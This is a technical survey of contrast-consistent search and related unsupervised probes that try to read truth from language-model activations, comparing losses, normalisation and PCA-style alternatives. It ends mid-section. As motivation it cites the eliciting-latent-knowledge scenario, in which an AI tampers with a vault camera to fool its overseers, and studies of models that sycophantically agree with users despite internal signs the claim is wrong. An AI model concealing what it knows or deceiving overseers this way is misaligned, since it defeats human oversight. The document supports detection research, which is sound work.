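# Variants of contrast-consistent search and comparisons of unsupervised targets for finding truth in language models

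## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for sorting statements into true and false using a language model's internal activations rather than the text it writes. Activations are the long vectors of numbers that the model computes at every layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). CCS looks for a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. It is trained without labels marking which statements are true, and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and other researchers have since replaced or extended nearly every part of it.

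### Latent knowledge

A model's output does not reliably reflect the information in the model. Burns and colleagues attribute this to training. A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. But representing truth helps a model predict text, so the model may well compute the right answer internally even when it outputs a wrong one. Information that is present in the activations but missing from the output is called latent knowledge.

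This was largely conjecture in 2022, but the evidence for it is now fairly good. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models, sampled a thousand answers to each question, and compared ways of ranking the correct answers above the incorrect ones. A linear classifier on the activations did this better than any score they computed from the models' output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Because they trained the classifier on labelled answers, the result is evidence that the activations contain this information, but not that anyone could find it without labels.

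Other work concerns sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open-weight models and found in each a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that signal that a claim is wrong, both when the model assesses the claim in isolation and when a user presses the claim on it. Disabling these heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on factual questions. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the agreement. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) supports the same conclusion from behaviour alone: two models that accepted a user's false presupposition in the first turn of a conversation still picked the correct fact more than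 95% of the time in a separate two-option test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that the user's claim overrides the model's knowledge in the deeper layers of the network, which is relevant to choosing which layers to examine.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting at the overridden answer and gave its standard illustration. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. For each sequence of actions it might take, it predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and people approve the sequences whose predicted pictures look good. But some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but nobody can learn of the tampering by looking at the picture.

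One remedy is to train an additional component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using people's answers as the training data. But two different reporters would fit such data. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the vault into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly and different answers where people are mistaken, which is where a reporter would be useful. If a few of the human answers in the training data are wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so fits the data better than the direct translator does.

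This is the main reason to avoid human labels. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, claim only that an unsupervised method does not assume that the truth-values in the model agree with the ones people would assign. Such a method may still find the human simulator, because what people would say is also consistent under negation, at least for simple questions. A person who would answer "yes" would not also answer "no". Burns and colleagues start from the premise that few features in a model have the logical structure of truth, but even if that is so, human opinion is an obvious candidate for one of them.

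### Contrast pairs and activations

The method begins with a set of yes-no questions. "Are cats mammals?" will do as an example. From each question one builds a contrast pair by completing it in both ways:

x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes."
x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No."

One of these is true and the other false, and at this stage it does not matter which. The answers can be any two that exclude each other, not only "yes" and "no". Burns and colleagues used "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one for news articles.

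The model then processes each text, and its activations at a chosen layer and token are recorded as a vector, φ(x). By default, Burns and colleagues used the last layer and the last token, mostly for simplicity. By the last token, the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer. In two of their models, T5 and UnifiedQA, activations from the middle of the network gave better results than those from the end. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

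CCS can find only a distinction already present in the model's activations, so it fails if a classifier trained with labels on the same activations cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. According to Burns and colleagues, this requires the model to be able to evaluate the statement and to actually do so while it processes the text. They acknowledge that nobody knows precisely when both conditions hold.

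Next comes normalisation. The texts in a contrast pair differ in two conspicuous ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The first difference is much the easier to find, and it is useless. To remove it, one averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts to get a vector μ⁺, averages those of all the "No" texts to get μ⁻, and subtracts each average from its own group:

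φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺
φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose the "Yes" texts average 5.0 on one coordinate and the "No" texts average 1.0, and the cat pair has the values 5.4 and 0.6. The raw difference is 4.8, of which 4.0 comes from the answer word. Subtracting each group's average leaves 0.4 and −0.4. The remaining difference of 0.8 is specific to the question about cats, so it may be related to whether cats are mammals.

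Researchers often rescale the two groups as well. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, divide by each group's standard deviation, whereas Burns and colleagues divide by a quantity based on the average length of the vectors and say the choice is not essential. Subtracting the averages matters much more, and it assumes that the answer word and the truth do not vary together. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question in the set, they would vary together perfectly, and the subtraction would remove the average effect of both. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their data sets.

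### The probe and its loss

A linear probe is a small classifier that scores a text by projecting its activations onto a single direction. In CCS it has a weight vector θ, which gives the direction, and a number b, the bias:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p(x) looks like the probability that the text x is true. Training consists of adjusting θ and b to make a certain quantity, the loss, as small as possible. For one contrast pair the loss of Burns and colleagues is

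L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

and the full loss is the average of L over all the pairs. The expression in the first bracket is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. This is the consistency term. On its own it has a trivial minimum, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly. Hence the second term, the confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two outputs is close to zero.

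Some numbers make the interaction clearer.

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 exceed a sum of one by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the loss, and the smaller output adds another 0.04. The total is still only a fifth of the loss for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5. The row with 0.1 twice shows why the confidence term is not enough by itself. A probe that classified every statement as false would have a confidence term near zero, and only the consistency term would give that solution a high loss.

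The minimisation starts from a random direction and uses gradient descent, taking many small steps that each lower the loss. Different starting points can lead to different probes, so Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels. How much the starting point matters depends on the data. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from thirty random starts on the activations of Llama-2-7B at the answer token. On simple statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with almost no spread. On SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, mean accuracy was 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a single run could produce a good probe or a nearly useless one.

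### From two outputs to one answer

After training there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": p(x⁺), and one minus p(x⁻). They need not coincide, because the loss only encourages consistency. Burns and colleagues take their average,

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

and answer "Yes" if it exceeds 0.5. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 the average is 0.85, and cats are mammals.

Fry and colleagues noticed that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Since the sigmoid always increases, that happens exactly when θ·φ̃(x⁺) + b is greater than θ·φ̃(x⁻) + b. The bias cancels, and what remains is

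θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

The vector in brackets is the displacement of the pair, and the midpoint is the point halfway between the two activations. The midpoint affects the loss, and so influences which direction the search finds, but once θ is fixed it doesn't affect the answer. Shifting both activations of a pair by the same vector therefore leaves the answer unchanged.

CCS doesn't need a boundary that puts true texts on one side and false texts on the other. A probe that outputs 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" rates both texts as probably false, but it still answers "Yes" because 0.3 is higher. Fry and colleagues plotted one model's activations on BoolQ, a set of yes-no reading questions, and found that the surface where the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

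They also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder (which processes the input) gave confident outputs and was right 52% of the time, while a probe on its decoder (which generates the answer) gave outputs closer to 0.5 and was right 98% of the time. More recently, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the projected displacement itself as the score, instead of a probability.

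Schouten and Bloem distinguish two meanings of "truth direction": the direction that best *separates* the members of each pair, with one on either side of a boundary, and the direction of the displacement that would *move* the "No" activation to the "Yes" activation. The two coincide if truth is uncorrelated with everything else the activations encode, but can differ otherwise. CCS uses its consistency term to look for the separating direction.

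### Which end means "true"

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so a probe that gives 0.9 to true statements and 0.1 to false ones scores no better than a probe that does the reverse. CCS finds an axis but does not determine which end means "true". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, call this sign ambiguity.

To decide which group of statements was the true one, Burns and colleagues computed test accuracy under both readings and reported the higher. This uses labels to make a single binary choice, and it means that no probe can score below 50%. They also describe a way to make the choice by logic alone. Suppose that "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" end up in opposite groups. Then exactly one of them is true, so the conjunction "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false, and whichever group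 it falls into is the false group. This method requires the model to represent the truth of conjunctions as well as it represents the truth of their parts.

Mallen and colleagues use a small labelled validation set instead. They reverse the probe if its AUROC on that set is below 0.5, where AUROC is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. This use of labels can matter, because even some random directions reach a high AUROC once the better of their two signs is chosen. Mallen and colleagues therefore put random probes through the same procedure as a baseline.

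### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models that are small by present standards: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. The ten data sets covered sentiment in film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, inference, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. They drew 1,000 examples from each data set (500 from the smallest), trained CCS on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. They phrased every task in about nine ways. For comparison, they asked each model directly and took the answer it gave the higher probability, after adjusting the threshold so that each answer came out half the time. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets.

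CCS reached a mean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A classifier trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the accessible information. The gain also varied widely between models. T5 improved from 58.8% to 71.5%, which accounts for more than half of the mean gain, while UnifiedQA gained less than two points and RoBERTa did slightly worse with CCS. CCS also made accuracy less dependent on wording, reducing its standard deviation across different phrasings of a task from 6.1 points to 3.2.

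Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that the probe does more than recover the model's output indirectly. They gave product reviews to a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. No word was masked, and the proposed label was in the middle of the text, so the output at the final token should carry little information about the label. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for the best method they found that used the outputs. A probe trained on one data set also often worked on another, even when the two used different answer words, so it is unlikely that CCS had only picked up a quirk of a single task.

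The experiment most relevant to latent knowledge used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues placed a series of questions with absurd answers before the real one. These answers claimed, for example, that the square root of a banana is 42 and that telescopes work using beams the eye emits. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

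Taken at face value, this is the result one would hope for from a method that recovers knowledge the output conceals, but there are reasons for caution, most of which appear in the paper itself. The prefix had a large effect on only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, and direct answers from GPT-J and RoBERTa improved. A prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the cause may have been that the text was unusual rather than false. The robustness also depended on which part of the model CCS was applied to. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder. On the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the direct answers did.

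The prefix also expressed no view on the question being tested. It was nonsense about bananas and telescopes, so it contained no rival answer that a probe could mistake for the true one. A prompt that includes someone's opinion on the question is a harder case, because that opinion is as consistent under negation as the truth is. Burns and colleagues did not test this case, and in 2026 Canavan and colleagues found no technique that dealt reliably with prominent features of this sort.

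Variants can change several parts of the original method. The pairs can express a constraint other than negation, for instance that two paraphrases must receive the same score. Preprocessing can remove more than the trace of the answer word. The target, the quantity that the search minimises or maximises, can be something other than the two-term loss. For example, CRC-TPC, which Burns and colleagues proposed alongside CCS, takes the direction in which the displacements vary most. The sign rule can use logic or a few labels.

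## What the two terms of the original loss reward

The CCS loss has two terms, and what each does in training differs from what its inventors meant it to do. Write p for the probe's output on the "Yes" text of a pair and q for its output on the "No" text. The terms are then

consistency: (p + q − 1)²
confidence: [min{p, q}]²

Burns and colleagues consider both terms necessary, but they added the second, the confidence term, only to exclude the uninformative solution p = q = 0.5. In later experiments, the confidence term contributed much more to the method's success than this account suggests.

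### A bias towards "false"

Burns and colleagues also describe the confidence term as a form of the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The formula is slightly different, because it reaches zero when at least one of the two outputs is zero. It therefore rules out two true statements in a pair but allows two false ones. Two outputs of 0.9 and two outputs of 0.1 are equally inconsistent, since both pairs miss a sum of one by 0.8, but the total loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 for the first pair and 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65 for the second.

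Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that the term checks for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Suppose a probe had to output the same number k for every text. Its loss would be (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, although a probe with no information has no reason to lean towards "false". Their correction makes the term symmetric:

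[min{p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q}]²

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.65 |

The bias probably does limited damage, because the final answer depends only on which of the two outputs is higher, and lowering both leaves it unchanged. But the bias can still affect which direction the search finds. Published CCS results do not all use the same loss. Schouten and Bloem use the symmetric term, which removes the bias. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies CCS to pairs of harmful and harmless statements and gives the loss in its 2022 form.

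### Training with one term at a time

If the confidence term only excluded the solution at 0.5, any other way of excluding it should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem tested this on Llama-2-7B, using activations from layer 16 at the answer token and thirty random starts per condition. They chose five data sets on which ordinary CCS does well, so that they could attribute any failure to the missing term.

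A linear probe without a bias outputs 0.5 for every text only if its weight vector θ has a dot product of zero with every activation. This can happen if θ shrinks to zero length or points in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions always exist when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem prevented the first case by fixing the length of θ at one, and the second by removing those directions from the data before training. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

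| Data set | Both terms (CCS) | Confidence alone | Consistency alone | Consistency alone, both routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Removing the consistency term hardly changes accuracy except on IMDb, where it falls by six points and varies more between starts. Without the confidence term, the method mostly fails, even when the solution at 0.5 is blocked. Full CCS performs as well with the two restrictions as without them.

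The result fits poorly with the usual explanation of CCS, which is that it finds truth by using the logic of negation. The consistency term encodes this logic, yet the method works nearly as well without it, at least on these data sets. The contrast pairs still encode the logic, though, because every probe in the table learned from activations of opposite answers, normalised separately. The confidence term could succeed alone only because truth was already prominent in those activations.

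Probes trained with only the confidence term did not call everything false, although Burns and colleagues feared they might. Schouten and Bloem's probes have no bias term, and normalisation centres each group's activations on zero. Each group's projections therefore average zero, so no direction can put all the texts on one side.

### Why confidence favours high variance

A probe gives outputs near 0 or 1 only when the projections θ·φ̃(x) are far from zero. If θ has a fixed length, the only way to move them further from zero is to turn θ towards directions in which the activations vary widely. Schouten and Bloem therefore suspected that the confidence term pushes θ towards the first principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

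They tested this on IMDb by measuring how much of each learned direction lay within the space of the first few components. Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no part in it, and full CCS had more. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the very first component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

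The consistency term behaves in the opposite way because two outputs sum to one exactly when the two projections cancel, and they nearly cancel in any direction where both are tiny. A probe that outputs 0.501 and 0.499 is almost perfectly consistent, whatever its direction represents. Activation space has many such directions, and there is no particular reason for any of them to represent truth. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum of the two projections should be small *relative to* the spread of the activations, which they later formulate as an eigenproblem.

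A little algebra shows how the two terms divide the work. Let a and c be the projections of the "Yes" and the "No" activation, with no bias. The symmetric confidence term depends only on the larger of |a| and |c|, which equals

½ (|a − c| + |a + c|)

The difference a − c is the projected displacement, and the sum a + c is twice the projected midpoint. Either of them lowers the confidence term by the same amount. The term therefore rewards a direction that separates the two answers to each question as much as one that separates long reviews from short ones and gives both members of a pair the same extreme output. Only the consistency term distinguishes the two directions, because it is zero exactly when a + c is zero.

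Rewarding high variance helps when the difference between the members of a pair is also one of the largest differences in the data. Schouten and Bloem note that this is often so by construction, especially at the answer token, where they ran the ablation. But the loss still rewards variance when truth is less prominent. If another feature separates the members of each pair more widely than truth does, using that feature lowers both terms, and the loss does not penalize it.

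### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry and colleagues had reached a similar picture two years earlier, from the shape of the sigmoid. For each pair, take the displacement u = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and the pair sum v = φ̃(x⁺) + φ̃(x⁻), which is twice the midpoint. For a direction θ of length one, define two averages over all the pairs:

D = mean of (θ·u)², the mean squared displacement
M = mean of (θ·v)², the mean squared pair sum

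CCS favours outputs that lie far apart within a pair. Since the sigmoid always increases, one would expect the search to make D large. But the sigmoid flattens at both ends. Projections of 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27, which are 0.46 apart. Projections of 6 and 4 differ by just as much, yet the outputs are both above 0.98 and less than 0.02 apart. A large midpoint thus wastes the displacement, so the search has to keep M small while it makes D large. Fry and colleagues wrote this trade-off down directly:

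L = (λ − 1) D + λ M, with λ between 0 and 1

The paper's midpoint-displacement loss contains no sigmoid or probabilities. The paper acknowledges that its argument for this loss is heuristic, and the argument does not determine the weight λ.

Suppose one direction has D = 4 and M = 1, and another has D = 9 and M = 6. At λ = 0 the losses are −4 and −9, so the second direction is preferred because its displacement is larger. At λ = 0.9 they are 0.5 and 4.5, so the first is preferred because its pairs are better centred. With λ = 0 the loss selects the direction in which the displacements vary most, which is the CRC-TPC direction. With λ = 1 only the pair sum counts, and the search again finds the flat directions that made consistency alone fail.

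Fry and colleagues searched for the λ whose directions were most similar to those of twenty CCS probes. It lay between 0.90 and 0.99 for every model and data set. This gives displacement a weight of at most a tenth, which is consistent with the ablation because a small weight is enough to exclude flat directions. Flat directions have a loss of about zero, while at λ = 0.98 any direction whose D is more than 49 times its M has a negative loss. On this reading, CCS favors directions along which the two members of a pair lie far apart compared with how far their midpoint is from zero.

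### The comparison of targets

Fry and colleagues then compared targets on five data sets: IMDb reviews, Amazon reviews, BoolQ, AG News topics, and RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another. They took activations from the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, from DeBERTa, and from GPT-Neo, a small text-generating model. They used 600 examples from each data set for training and 400 for testing.

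They ran the midpoint-displacement loss twice, once with the λ that made it imitate CCS best and once with the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the training examples. Choosing the second λ requires labels. Two further losses, mean absolute (MA) and square mean root (SMR), use the typical size of the displacement and how much that size varies between pairs. PCA here is another name for CRC-TPC. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the data sets, and its last column gives the average cosine similarity to the twenty CCS probes.

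| Target | UnifiedQA encoder | UnifiedQA decoder | DeBERTa | GPT-Neo | Average | Similarity to CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 68.6 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 0.78 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ closest to CCS | 69.0 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 57.6 | 71.8 | 0.63 |
| Midpoint-displacement, most accurate λ | 74.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 59.0 | 75.6 | 0.38 |
| MA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 0.14 |
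| SMR | 74.2 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 55.6 | 72.6 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 73.8 | 75.3 | 86.1 | 57.4 | 73.1 | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.6 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 0.02 |
| Supervised | 88.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 75.8 | 86.7 | 0.36 |

The imitation of CCS is good but incomplete. Its similarity to CCS probes is 0.63, which is far above chance in a space of a thousand dimensions, and CCS probes have a similarity of only 0.78 to one another.

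With the most accurate λ, the midpoint-displacement loss beats CCS by 4.5 points on average. Nearly all of this gain comes from four of the twenty combinations of activations and data set: BoolQ on UnifiedQA's encoder (from 52% to 78%), BoolQ and AG News on DeBERTa (from 66% to 81% and from 50% to 83%), and IMDb on GPT-Neo (from 62% to 77%). In three of these the best λ was zero, which turns the loss into PCA, and in the fourth it was about 0.1, which makes it close to PCA.

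PCA needs no λ, so comparing it with CCS is fairer. PCA leads by two points on average, but the gap depends heavily on the activations. PCA is ahead by nearly nine points on DeBERTa and behind by nearly eight on UnifiedQA's decoder, where it classifies 77% of the Amazon reviews correctly and CCS classifies 94%. In Burns and colleagues' larger test, CCS beat CRC-TPC by 71.2% to 70.1%, so neither average is a good reason to prefer one target in a new setting.

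Fry and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss matters less than the contrast pairs. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, had already concluded this from the 2022 results. Farquhar and colleagues add that CCS and PCA give the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. This is compatible with the low similarities in the table, because very different directions can still put the same displacements on the same side of zero. On IMDb with DeBERTa, CCS scores 95.5% and PCA 95.0%, although their directions are almost at right angles.

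The bottom two rows give a scale for these differences. On GPT-Neo, CCS does slightly worse than random directions. On AG News, a supervised probe classifies about 95% of the examples correctly from UnifiedQA's or GPT-Neo's activations, so the activations contain the information needed to classify them, but none of the six unsupervised targets reaches 60%.

### The outputs as probabilities

A probability forecast is calibrated if the events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. The CCS loss doesn't compare the outputs with how often they are right, so they could be calibrated only by luck. They can be far off, as Fry and colleagues found on BoolQ, where a probe with confident outputs performed at about chance and one with less confident outputs was nearly always right.

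Changing the length of θ changes the probe's confidence but not its answers. A projection of 0.4 gives an output of 0.60, and making θ ten times as long raises the output for the same text to 0.98. If the two projections of each pair sum to zero, lengthening θ always lowers the loss, so the probe's apparent confidence depends partly on how long the training ran and how fast the weights could grow.

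Burns and colleagues left calibration to future work. Sadiekh and colleagues warn that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense and that the scores of contradictory statements may not sum to one.

Training a probe on labels does not by itself make its outputs well calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained supervised linear probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions in four open-weight models. They found that the probes' raw outputs were severely miscalibrated when compared with observed frequencies. Standard corrections such as Platt scaling fit a curve to additional labelled examples, which someone using CCS as intended would not have.

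The outputs can still be used to rank statements, but their confidence is a poor indicator of whether a probe has found the truth. Confident outputs lower the loss whether or not they are correct, so choosing between probes by their loss can select the worse one. Burns and colleagues made this kind of choice for models with both an encoder and a decoder, using the activations that generally gave the lower loss.

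## Variance and relative contrast as targets

If the contrast pairs matter more than the loss, a much simpler search on the same pairs should find almost the same answers. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2022 with two methods they call contrastive representation clustering (CRC). Both sort the displacements of the pairs into two groups, without using probabilities or a consistency term. If the members of a pair differ mainly in truth, the displacement should run from false to true when the right answer is "Yes" and from true to false when it is "No".

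### Clustering the displacements

CRC-TPC projects each displacement onto the top principal component and splits the displacements into two groups by the sign of the projection. Linear algebra gives the direction exactly, so there is no random starting point. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied a similar idea to word vectors in 2016, when they found a gender direction from the differences between words such as "she" and "he".

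CRC-TPC relies on the idea that a direction that separates two groups well should have high variance. Burns and colleagues point out a weakness in this reasoning. One could make a layer's activations ten times as long in some direction and shrink the next layer's weights to match. The variance in that direction would be a hundred times larger, but the network would behave the same.

Their other method, bimodal salience search, avoids the problem by using a ratio. Let z be the projection of a displacement onto θ. The search minimises

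L(θ) = [var(z | z < 0) + var(z | z ≥ 0)] / var(z)

which is small when the projections form two tight groups on either side of zero. Suppose that four displacements have the projections −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 on one direction and −3, −1, 1 and 3 on another. The variances are 4.01 and 5, so CRC-TPC prefers the more spread-out projections. The ratios are 0.005 and 0.4, so bimodal salience search prefers the tight groups. Doubling all the projections would leave both ratios unchanged. The price is that no formula gives the minimum. Burns and colleagues ran gradient descent from twenty random starts and kept the direction with the lowest loss.

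Farquhar and colleagues also tested the standard clustering algorithm k-means with two clusters. It places two centres among the displacements, assigns each displacement to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Because normalised displacements average zero, the centres of two equally large groups lie opposite each other and the boundary passes through the origin, as it does in CRC-TPC. K-means and CRC-TPC performed similarly in all their experiments.

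None of these methods determines which group is true, so the sign ambiguity of CCS remains. CRC-TPC is still used as a baseline, for instance in Canavan and colleagues' 2026 experiments. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a similar method that takes the top component of the differences between paired examples and fixes the sign by a majority rule over labelled examples. The paper adds that the difference between the two class averages, which can be computed with enough labels, often recovers directions better.

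The order of subtraction matters. Displacements in CCS data run from "No" to "Yes", so their truth component changes sign from question to question, and subtracting the average displacement preserves it. If every displacement ran from incorrect to correct, subtracting the average would remove much of the truth direction.

### The comparison of 2022 and Emmons's argument

Burns and colleagues compared the two CRC methods with CCS on their six models and ten data sets. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, and its last column leaves out T0.

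| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| CRC-TPC | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| Bimodal salience search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |

An appendix to the same paper gives slightly higher means for what appears to be the same setting, 70.1% for CRC-TPC and 70.2% for bimodal salience search. With either set of means, the gap is one or two points, and the paper reports a standard error of up to 0.8 points for such averages.

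Emmons argued that the normalised pairs must account for most of the performance of CCS, whereas other researchers, in his experience, explained it almost entirely by the loss. CRC-TPC reaches 97% of the accuracy of CCS and bimodal salience search reaches 98%. Both use the same normalised pairs as CCS, but neither has a loss term for logical consistency.

Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so the percentages make the methods look a little closer than they are. Measured as gains over guessing, CRC-TPC achieves about 91% of the CCS gain, and bimodal salience search about 93%. This barely weakens the argument, which other results from the 2022 paper also support. One test put absurd questions and answers before the real question. This prefix changed the mean accuracy of each CRC method by at most 0.1 points, so resistance to such prompts does not depend on the CCS loss. CCS also often needed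 very few unlabelled pairs, and sometimes did well with only one, which suggests that the direction is easy to find.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern on Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. At most layers, k-means and CRC-TPC did as well as CCS or better, and at the layer they used for their main experiments, accuracy varied less between random seeds.

The exception is T0, on which CRC-TPC reaches only 58.9% accuracy, almost nineteen points less than CCS, with a standard deviation of 13 points across phrasings. Burns and colleagues excluded T0 because its training had inflated the accuracy of its direct answers, but that is a weaker reason to exclude it from a comparison of CCS and CRC-TPC, which both use its activations rather than its answers. Including T0 would lower the 97% to 93% and leave bimodal salience search at 98%. The obvious explanation is that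 truth still separates T0's displacements into two groups but no longer accounts for the most variance.

Emmons suspected that the remaining gap between the methods came from the bias b, which CCS has and the CRC methods lack. The bias could cause this gap only by changing the direction that training finds, because it cancels out when the answers are computed.

### Confidence and consistency in the variance

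CRC-TPC has no term for logical consistency, but its target rewards consistency all the same. For a direction θ, let A be the projection of the "Yes" activation and B the projection of the "No" activation. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = E[(A − B)²] − (E[A − B])²

where E stands for the average over all pairs. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives

Var(A − B) = (E[A²] − E[A]²) + (E[B²] − E[B]²) − 2(E[AB] − E[A]E[B])
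= Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance of the displacements reduces to E[A²] + E[B²] − 2E[AB]. The two squared terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which the confidence term of CCS also rewards. The last term, −2E[AB], is positive when A and B tend to have opposite signs, as the scores of a statement and its negation should. Maximising the variance therefore rewards both confidence and negation consistency.

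Emmons published this decomposition in 2023 and credited it to Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI later restated it for whole matrices of activations in *VINC-S* (2024), in reply to the objection that nothing connects the top principal component with truth. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) use the same identity to identify a problem for CCS. If the CCS loss and the variance of the displacements reward the same things, CCS will also favour whatever differs most within the pairs.

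CRC-TPC also has a limitation: it maximises a sum, which can be large even when one of its terms is negative. If Var(A) and Var(B) are large enough, CRC-TPC selects the direction even when A and B usually have the same sign, the opposite of negation consistency.

### One family of targets

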